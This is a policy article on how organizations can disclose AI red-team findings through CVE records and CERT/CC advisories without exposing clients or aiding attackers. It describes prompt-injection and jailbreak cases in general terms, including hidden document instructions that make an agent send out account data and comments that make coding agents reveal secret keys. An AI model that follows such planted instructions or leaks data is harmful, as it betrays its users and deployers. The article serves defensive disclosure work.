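# Sharing AI red-team findings across organizations without exposing clients or enabling attacks

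## What a red-team finding contains and who its release can hurt

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Computer security has long used it, but AI companies took it up only recently, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues recount in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). Red-teamers prompt an AI model and study its responses, which might include weapon-making instructions that the developer (the company that trains and offers the model) meant it to withhold. When they test an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a code runner, they study its actions. An agent often belongs to a deployer, an organization that builds someone else's model into its own product.

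A finding is a weakness the testers discover, together with the evidence for it. It goes first to the client, the organization that commissioned the test or whose system the testers attacked. Other organizations may unknowingly have the same weakness. Whether to tell them, and how much, depends on what the finding contains.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of a system's stated or implied safety or security policy, and an "incident" as a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Most red-team findings are flaws, and organizations share them to keep them from becoming incidents elsewhere.

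### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attack recur in AI red teaming, and people often confuse them (Willison, 2024). One is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the person typing the prompt, so NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks".

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without touching the system, by placing text in material that the system will later read and treat as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, because some people also use "prompt injection" for hostile text that users type themselves.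 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prefers "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

For disclosure, jailbreaks and prompt injections differ mainly in whom they hurt and who can fix them. A jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, and the developer controls the safeguards that failed. A prompt injection endangers the agent's own user or the deployer, and whoever wrote the software around the model may have to make part of the fix.

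### One finding, seven levels of detail

In an invented case, a bank runs a support agent that reads documents uploaded by customers, looks up accounts and sends messages. The bank hires a testing firm, which hides instructions in an uploaded document. The agent follows them and sends account data to an address the testers control. The firm traces the weakness to the model, which gives text in a document the same weight as instructions from the bank, and to a tool library, a package of ready-made code that connects the model to files and messages. The library passes hidden text to the model without marking it and sends messages without checking the recipient. Many other companies use the same library, some with this model and some with another.

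The bank, the developer, the library's maintainers and those other companies all have an interest in this finding, but they need different parts of it.

| Level of detail | In the bank's case | Who gains from it | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A bank's support agent sent out account data in a test | Regulators, and deployers deciding whether to test their own agents | A hint about where to look |
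| Affected systems and severity | Model and version, library version, full account records exposed | The developer, the maintainers, every company that runs either product | A list of targets |
| General class of technique | Prompt injection through hidden text in uploads | Anyone who builds or tests a similar agent | A starting point for a skilled attacker |
| Detection rule or fix | Remove hidden text; refuse messages to unknown addresses | Deployers, even those that never see the attack | What the defense looks for, and so how to avoid it |
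| Exact prompt | The hidden lines, word for word | The developer and maintainers, who must reproduce the failure | A working attack |
| Harmful output | The message with the account data | Whoever has to confirm the severity | Customers' personal data |
| Client's identity and setup | The bank's name, the agent's instructions, tools and permissions | The bank itself, and seldom anyone else | Reputation, trade secrets, a plan of the system |

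The second level takes more work than it seems to. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw, they need to know which model and version the reporter used, how the reporter accessed it, and where, because laws vary by location. One product name can cover several model families, versions and modes, offered on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

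Severity is even harder to judge because it depends on the client's setup. The same model can send out account data if it has access to the bank's tools, but not if it only chats. In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute listed how to judge severity without knowing the deployment as an open question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A testing firm that removes everything about the client's setup therefore removes the information that shows others why the finding matters. It can usually keep the type of setup ("an agent that reads uploads and can send messages") and remove the rest.

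The class of technique in a red-team finding is often already public. NIST's taxonomy describes dozens of them, and naming one gives an informed attacker little. Specific templates are more useful to attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack agents. It includes a few sample attack texts to illustrate broad strategies, but only outlines the five most widely reusable templates, to prevent misuse.

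Some detection rules reveal much more about an attack than others. A filter that searches for one known phrase reveals that phrase and, as David C points out, stops very little, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. A rule that restricts what the agent may do, such as refusing to message unknown addresses, protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet and reveals almost nothing about the attack that worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful about filters, at least for jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, that is a good reason to share real examples privately with other defenders.

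The exact prompt is the core of the exploit detail, the part of a finding that lets a reader repeat the attack. In agent testing, it also tends to contain client information. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew the precise action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would first have to find out details such as the names of the available tools. The hidden lines in the bank's document would probably mention a tool and a type of record, so publishing them would give the next attacker some of that information. Deleting those words may break the attack, and then the developer cannot reproduce it. The testing firm can solve this by rebuilding the attack on a dummy agent that has the same model and library but contains nothing from the bank, though somebody has to pay for the extra work.

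A recipient seldom needs all of the harmful output in a finding. Barton-Cooper, who works at the research program MATS, redacted the evidence of chemical-weapon guidance in a jailbreak report sent to xAI in October 2025. With some material, even a well-meant report can create a legal problem. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, and child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that people filing reports could accidentally distribute illegal material.

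### Three dangers

The obvious danger is that attackers will learn from a published finding. A powerful jailbreak posted on social media works for everyone who reads the post until the developer blocks it, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that publishing openly before a fix is unsafe. Most of this risk comes from the exact prompt.

A report can expose the client even if it doesn't help anyone repeat the attack. Printing the bank's name next to the words "account data" is enough to frighten customers. The agent's setup can also be worth money, and NIST notes that companies may regard the written instructions they give a model as commercial secrets. If the bank has not finished its repairs, attackers can use its name to find a target that is still vulnerable.

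Sharing a finding can also harm whoever shares it. Independent testers may break a developer's usage rules just by probing for harmful outputs, and Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, read broadly, can deter research altogether. Hired testers have usually signed non-disclosure agreements. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, and they observe that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. This third danger begins at the first level of detail, the bare statement that a flaw exists. That statement does not enable an attack and need not name a client, but the developer can still lose a sale, or the tester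 a contract, because of it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed period has run out. This guards reasonably well against attackers, but it does less to protect a client whose system a knowledgeable reader could recognize from the general description.

### Why flaws spread

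One strong reason to share findings despite these dangers is that the same flaw is often present in systems that nobody has tested for it. NIST distinguishes universal attacks, which work across many different requests to a model, from transferable attacks, which work on models other than the one where the attacker found them.

Dziemian and colleagues used data from a recent competition to measure how often attacks that beat one model also work on others. Over about three weeks, 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had success rates of 44 to 81 percent on the other 12. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked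 on Opus. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks together succeeded in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on nine models.

Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could see a trick succeed on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate the figures. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in a separate test. When an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models were also hijacked on that task 82.5 percent of the time on average.

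The asymmetry makes it hard to decide what to release. Other developers most need the findings against the most resistant model, but those findings also do the most damage if attackers get them. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their release by audience with this in mind. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that had worked on no closed model. Each participating developer got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the British and American government institutes got everything. Read literally, that split gives the 44 Opus attacks to Anthropic and the two government institutes, but not to the other companies whose models those attacks beat in the rerun, unless the rerun counted as data about their models too.

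Flaws also spread through shared components. Many products are built on a small number of models, and NIST points out that a weakness in one model can affect a wide range of applications and their users. AI systems also use third-party plugins and code, as the bank did with its tool library. Several parties may then each be responsible for part of the fix. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that organizations subscribe to reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive everything tagged with its model Llama 3.3.

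Little of this happens by default. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers who find a flaw tell one developer but not the other affected companies. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports do not routinely pass them on. In the bank's case, the bank would ordinarily fix its own support agent. The developer might hear of the flaw, but the library's other users probably would not.

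### Why a flaw in a model is harder to pin down

A model can give different answers on different runs, whereas a bug in ordinary software is either present or not, and a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed; even on the Claude and GPT models, up to half did not work a second time. One screenshot is therefore weak evidence, and Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Unfortunately, an attacker would also want the second kind of report.

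Findings about hosted models, which customers use over the internet without having a copy, are also hard to verify. Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem after it is repaired. If the bank's developer updates its model the day after the test, the testing firm may be unable to show that the problem existed, and another deployer that tries the attack and sees it fail cannot tell whether its system is safe or the attack failed by chance.

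Repairs are also often partial. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, advises builders to assume that an attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports.

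The bank's finding therefore has two parts, a software bug and a model weakness. The library's maintainers can fix their code and release a new version, and every company that uses it can check which version it has. The model's developer can train it to resist hidden instructions more often, but some attacks will still succeed, so an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy before publication) has no obvious end date. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each specific attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability. They also expect these cases to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties than software bugs do.

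## The CVE program and flaws in AI agents

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has long kept a public catalog of software flaws. It gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a short record, so that software makers, customers and governments know they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE runs the program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. In April 2026 the catalog held about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

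CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are authorized to assign CVE numbers within a set scope. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products, and others are researchers, bug-bounty companies or national response teams. They all work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25.

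### From report to public record

If the testing firm in the bank example wants a CVE number for the flaw in the tool library, it first has to approach the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the product's maker, which has a right of first refusal. If the library's maintainers are a CNA and agree that the flaw exists but don't want to number it, the firm can ask a "CNA of last resort" to do so. MITRE (2026) has that role and also handles requests when the maker is not a CNA. If the maintainers deny that the flaw is a vulnerability, the firm has to open a dispute. Once a flaw is public, a CNA that has not answered within 72 hours loses its right of first refusal, and a supervising organization, the Root, decides whether the flaw should get a number.

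A CNA can reserve a CVE number while the flaw is still secret, which gives everyone working on the fix a common label. The program sets no embargo, so the finder and the maker agree on one themselves. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the CNA must withdraw the number. The CNA can publish the record before a fix is available, and must publish it within 72 hours of making the number public.

A record must name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public source. It should also list the fixed versions. CNAs normally pick the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of mistakes that make software insecure. They can add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach the system, whether the attack needs an account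 or a victim's click, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems.

A CVE record therefore covers the first four of the seven levels of detail in a red-team finding: the flaw's existence, the affected systems and severity, the general class, and the fix. It doesn't need the exact prompt or the harmful output, and it has no field for the client. The CVE rules also suit shared components. All products that contain the library's faulty code share one CVE number, and a company that updates its copy refers to that number instead of requesting another. Every other user of the library could learn of the flaw without learning that a bank's test had uncovered it.

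The public source that a record links to may reveal more than the record does. In November 2026 VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published a record for the AI tool DeepSeek-Reasonix with a link tagged "exploit". The record appears in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response center.

Under a clause new in August 2026, a CNA must offer finders a way to request a CVE number without accepting terms that restrict publication, or it loses its right of first refusal. This keeps a maker from blocking a record through the terms of its reporting form. The clause does not release the testing firm from its confidentiality agreement with the bank.

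### Two agent flaws with numbers

The best-known agent flaw in the CVE catalog is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions could make Copilot send a user's private data to an attacker. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the research group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by June. The attack required no click from the victim, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

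Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is closer to the library in the bank example. It is a package of tools that developers install and connect to their own agents. One tool runs code and is supposed to ask a human for consent first. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to bypass that step and run any code on the agent's computer.

The table compares the two records as they appear on GCVE, a European site that republishes CVE data. EchoLeak's record comes from GCVE (2025), and Amazon's comes from GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

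| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Strands consent bypass (CVE-2026-78379) |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Number reserved | April 9, 2025 | August 24, 2026 |
| Record published | June 11, 2025 | August 25, 2026 |
| Affected versions | A dash | All before 0.8.5 |
| What customers must do | Nothing | Install 0.8.5 or later |
| Weakness class | CWE-74, injection | CWE-1427, prompt injection |
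| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NIST) | 9.2 (CVSS 4.0) or 8.1 (CVSS 3.1) |

Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak says that an AI "command injection" in Copilot "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". Customers cannot tell from this what kind of data was at risk, for how long, or whether their own organization was exposed. Aim Labs' write-up gives more detail, but the CVE record did not link to it until August 2025, when the CVE Program, not Microsoft, added the link.

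Amazon's description is only two sentences long but much more specific, naming the faulty tool and the way to bypass the consent step. Developers can use these details to check whether their agents are at risk, but a skilled attacker can also use them against anyone who has not upgraded.

Neither record includes the finder's name or the date of the original report. Amazon may have known of the flaw for weeks before it reserved a CVE number, so the single day between reservation and publication does not show how fast the company worked.

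The severity scores also need caution. NIST adds its own scores to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and NIST agreed on how easy EchoLeak was to carry out, but disagreed on whether the damage reached beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. A June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reports that a US inspector general's audit found that NIST's scores matched those of independent assessors only 12 percent of the time.

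Makers also get severity wrong. In June 2026, Citrix said a flaw in its network products could crash them. About six weeks later, researchers showed that an attacker could use it to take full control of them (*Policy Pulse*, August 2026).

### Counting prompt injections

Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian proposed CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, in June 2024. CIRCL listed 29 records under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, and GCVE listed 19 a month earlier. For comparison, the whole CVE catalog grew by about 174 records a day in early 2026.

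The low count partly reflects how CNAs file flaws. EchoLeak, for example, is not among the 29. Microsoft first filed it under CWE-77 (command injection), then moved it to the broader CWE-74 in February 2026, according to the change history on yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Under the official guidance for CWE-1427, another class may fit better when the hostile text comes from a third-party source or when the attack is a jailbreak. Attacks through third-party text are the main danger for agents, so a deployer who searches the catalog for CWE-1427 will miss some of the most relevant records.

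A fuller count requires reading the CVE descriptions. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) presents an automated system that does this for records from 2021 to 2025, sorting them into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on the AI itself.

The records that do cite the class reached the catalog by several routes. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, published one in October 2026 for a flaw that its own employee had found, with three fixed versions available. A company can therefore publish an internal finding without an outsider forcing it to. The security company VulnCheck, also a CNA, published one in August for a flaw that had been public since March in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents.

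### Why a jailbreak fits badly

The bug in the bank's tool library fits well in a CVE record. The model's tendency to follow instructions in documents is much harder to fit, and jailbreaks are harder still.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may not refuse to assign a number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud. When a flaw affects only hosted services, the CNA tags the record to show this, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision, it should lean toward assigning a number.

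The trouble begins with the definition of a vulnerability. It requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and refers to "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition of a flaw in *FLARE-AI* is almost the same but adds safety policies, and that addition matters a great deal for jailbreaks. When a jailbroken model explains how to make a weapon, it has leaked nobody's data and damaged no system. CVSS would give such an event a score of zero, because it counts only those three kinds of harm. (A separate Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale exists for this reason.)

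It is also hard to tell a vulnerability from expected behavior. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" is normally not a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. The clause does not mention AI, but it fits the filters and training that keep a model from answering harmful requests well, since these are expected to fail sometimes. A universal jailbreak would be a better candidate for a CVE entry, because its finder could argue that a safeguard that fails on nearly everything is fundamentally ineffective.

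Customers normally use a CVE record to learn which version to stop using and which to install. A record for a flaw in a model may have no "fixed" version to list, because repairs to models are often partial. Customers of a hosted model also have nothing to install, but that alone doesn't rule out a record, since the same was true of EchoLeak, which received one. EchoLeak differed in that it violated a clear boundary by letting outsiders read a company's private data.

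OpenAI, a CNA for its own products, has written most of these objections into policy. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" and asks people to report them through other channels. The company generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so it excludes findings by the company's own testers, whereas GitLab published one such finding.

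OpenAI's refusal to assign CVE numbers to most server-side flaws is hard to reconcile with the rule against refusing solely because a flaw is in a cloud service, although the word "generally" gives OpenAI some leeway. A finder who has already disclosed a flaw publicly could test this, because the Root has to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability when a CNA announces in advance that it will not assign a number.

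Others want to assign CVE numbers to the software around the model instead. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues, for example, that when an attacker copies a model by querying it, the model is working normally and the service has failed to control access and output. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the program's AI working group also said in a draft playbook that most problems arise in applications, not in models.

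The numbering rules support the same conclusion. If there is a secure way to use a component, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. An agent that reads hostile text but cannot send messages is much safer than one that can do both, so the bank's developer could reasonably argue that a secure option exists and the bank didn't choose it.

Assigning CVE numbers to applications makes sense for repairs, since the fix is often made in the application. In August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI published a way to steal users' conversations from xAI's assistant and stressed that it could be stopped without changing the model. xAI had acknowledged the report in June but, by Adversa's account, gave no timeline and did not answer two later messages. *Policy Pulse* warns that a company which sends everything labeled "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety team will misroute this kind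 of flaw.

When a flaw in one application gets a CVE number, the makers of other products built on the same model get no warning. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often carry over even between models from different companies. The CVE catalog has no good place to record that shared weakness, so CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordinator, has used public advisories for some jailbreaks instead.

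CISA has told federal agencies that the CVE catalog "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and that they should also fix flaws that have no CVE number. The gaps it names are in web applications and login systems, not AI, but a deployer would still be unwise to treat the lack of a CVE number as a sign of safety.

### Three confirmed flaws without a number

Sometimes a flaw has no CVE number even though one would have been useful. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on three agents that help programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. An outsider could make all three reveal secret access keys by writing instructions in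 comments or titles.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the flaw and paid for the report. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none issued a CVE number or a public advisory, so people on older versions were unaware of the risk.

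GitHub, already a CNA, called the problem a known architectural limitation. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 on the CVSS scale, but also replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to Guan's report, reposted by ThreatCluster. If Anthropic never promised protection against prompt injection, the attack arguably broke no explicit policy. It may still have broken an implicit one, because few people would expect a security tool to expose their keys to a stranger.

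The fixes were partial. Google added warnings to the agent's written instructions, and Anthropic blocked one command and updated its documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording.

A flaw can get a CVE record even if its fix is incomplete. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should number and publish a flaw when people other than the maker have to act or assess their risk. Users who stayed on an old version were in that position, and the usual objection to numbering flaws in hosted models did not apply to them. Amazon's consent bypass was a similar failure in comparable software, and its users got a version number and an instruction to upgrade.

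Guan's report on Comment and Control linked to a working demonstration, which was the sensitive part of the finding. No official record listed the versions users should stop using, although that information was harmless. A short CVE record would have given attackers nothing they could not already read in the report.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that CISA and MITRE had granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status to assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models discover in certain software. This new role does not close the gap. OpenAI now has two roles, one for its own products and one for other people's.

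The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms. Its detailed requirements deal with how an AI company should contact the supplier of a vulnerable product and what to do if the supplier is unresponsive. They do not require a company to assign a CVE ID to a jailbreak of its own model. One sentence, about focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications", could suggest that the pilot covers the companies' own models, but the detailed requirements do not support that reading.

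An AI company in the pilot must have reproducible evidence of each flaw and have a person check it. It may not assign a CVE number if the supplier is a CNA. If Anthropic's model found a flaw in an OpenAI product, for example, the number would have to come from OpenAI. A supplier that is not a CNA can choose any CNA to handle the flaw. If no CNA has assigned a number and published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may do so itself.

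The 72-hour deadline does not oblige anyone to publish, but it is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. The AI company must also tell suppliers before it discloses a flaw publicly, keep avoidable exposure of unfixed flaws to a minimum and, where feasible, propose a fix. The text leaves open which of these duties takes priority when a maintainer asks for a month and the 72 hours have run out.

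The six-month trial ends with a formal review, after which the program may continue, change or drop it. If the trial began with Anthropic's designation, it ends in late January 2027.

### Too many reports

The pilot is partly a response to the growing number of reported flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVE records from notable organizations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly count before the announcement. These are published flaws, so junk reports alone cannot explain the strain.

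The CVE Program (2026) has published notes from a July 30 online forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants had seen incoming reports rise tenfold or more. They described duplicates, false alarms, backlogs and burnout. Because of AI, many bad reports are now long and polished, so readers can no longer dismiss them at a glance. Participants said AI helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but for many teams this did not make up for the extra volume. The organizers called their polls a beta test, and people overwhelmed by reports may have been more likely to attend.

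In a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE program exists to name flaws, that a longer list mostly means better detection, and that only a small share of records ever need urgent action. His argument is reasonable for people who use the catalog but less helpful to those who have to fill it. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August, and CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik expected the program to find a way to scale. Katie Noble, a member of the program's board who works at Intel, did not think it could keep up.

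Red-teamers who report an agent flaw now join this queue. Speakers at the forum asked finders for short reports with a working demonstration, tests and, if possible, a proposed fix. Busy maintainers have good reason to want these, but a working demonstration can also help attackers or expose the client. The bank's testing firm would therefore do best to send one built on the dummy agent.

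## CERT/CC's public advisories on jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a coordinator, a third party that passes a finding to every affected maker and manages its publication. It has done this for software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CISA sponsors its public advisories, and two from early 2025 dealt with jailbreaks.

CERT/CC practices coordinated disclosure: it tells the affected vendors first, and the public after a fix or an agreed period. Software vendors and researchers developed this practice for bugs that a programmer can remove. Jailbreaks seldom have such a clean fix, so the two advisories are a useful test of how well the practice applies to them.

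### How a case moves through CERT/CC

The bank's testing firm could report the flaw in the tool library to CERT/CC instead of directly to the maintainers. CERT/CC staff check that the report is correct and decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept, they contact the maintainers and pass on the firm's name unless the firm asks them to withhold it. The maintainers can log in to a shared portal to read the report, and CERT/CC works with them to develop and test a fix.

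CERT/CC then helps warn other companies whose products contain the faulty code, and tries to get them the fix before the flaw becomes public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early disclosure to trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including makers whose products are not vulnerable. This can extend to outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Because these parties may receive details before publication, the testing firm should remove everything about the bank before it files the report.

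One or two weeks before the planned date, CERT/CC sends a draft of the advisory to the maintainers and the firm for comment. It posts statements from makers even when they disagree with its assessment. It can also assign a CVE number if nobody else has. If the maintainers never reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the other affected companies, sends the maintainers a reminder and publishes anyway.

CERT/CC has the final say over its own advisory, but the finder still owns the information. The finder can therefore end the embargo at any time by publishing, unless a contract with the client forbids it.

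### Forty-five days or ninety

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report or first tries to contact the maker (its documents mention both starting points), whether or not a fix exists. It announced this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploit code, which shows how to carry out an attack.

The argument for publishing a flaw without a fix is that flaws tend not to stay secret anyway. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to publish a flaw themselves to make the company act. CERT/CC sees no benefit in shortening its 45-day deadline, which is already tough for a large organization to meet. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core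 of an operating system.

Google's security research team, Project Zero, gives makers twice as long as CERT/CC does. Under a policy it has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019), the team publishes a report after 90 days. If the maker releases a fix before then, the team publishes the report 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also been testing an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that a fix can get stuck between companies. When the maker of a component sends a fix to the companies that use it, users aren't protected until those companies build the fix into their products and the users install the update. In November 2026, the team's public list of these notices,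 *Reporting Transparency*, showed several flaws reported to Apple on October 30, with deadlines on January 28, 2027. The bank's tool library has the same problem, since its users can't plan to install a fix until they know it is coming.

### One jailbreak, one company

CERT/CC published the first of the two advisories, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on January 30, 2025. It concerned "Time Bandit", a jailbreak found by David Kuszmar that confused ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC had notified OpenAI 45 days earlier, on December 16, 2024.

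CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. One version worked without a login. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. This is useful to a developer because it suggests that one safeguard detected the attack but did not stop the system from answering.

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated this vulnerability" and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder. However, the list of notified companies gives OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and notes that CERT/CC had received no statement from it. The advisory does not say when or how the vulnerability was fixed, or give any retest results. A company that had built its own product on the same model could not tell whether the fix covered that product or only ChatGPT.

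### Two jailbreaks, eight services

The second advisory, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), followed on April 25. Kuszmar had found a jailbreak called "Inception", which used fictional scenarios, and Jacob Liddle had found another that involved asking the model how it should not reply.

Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of them except Meta AI. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service it affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. Dziemian and colleagues later measured this kind of transferable flaw in agents. A finder who reported either jailbreak to only one developer would have left at least six others uninformed.

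A coordinator is supposed to solve that problem by telling everyone at about the same time. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on March 18, 38 days before publication, and X, the company listed for Grok, on April 8, 17 days before. Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

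The advisory includes a reply only from DeepSeek. In a statement dated March 27, the company called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It said the internal settings the model seemed to reveal in the example were invented, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's list marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, while the text above it names DeepSeek among the affected services. The two are consistent if DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak worked but denied that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The same disagreement over whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities keeps them out of the CVE catalog.

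CERT/CC noted that it had received no statement from any of the other six companies. Yet it also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services. It did not name these vendors, so readers could not tell which services had become safer.

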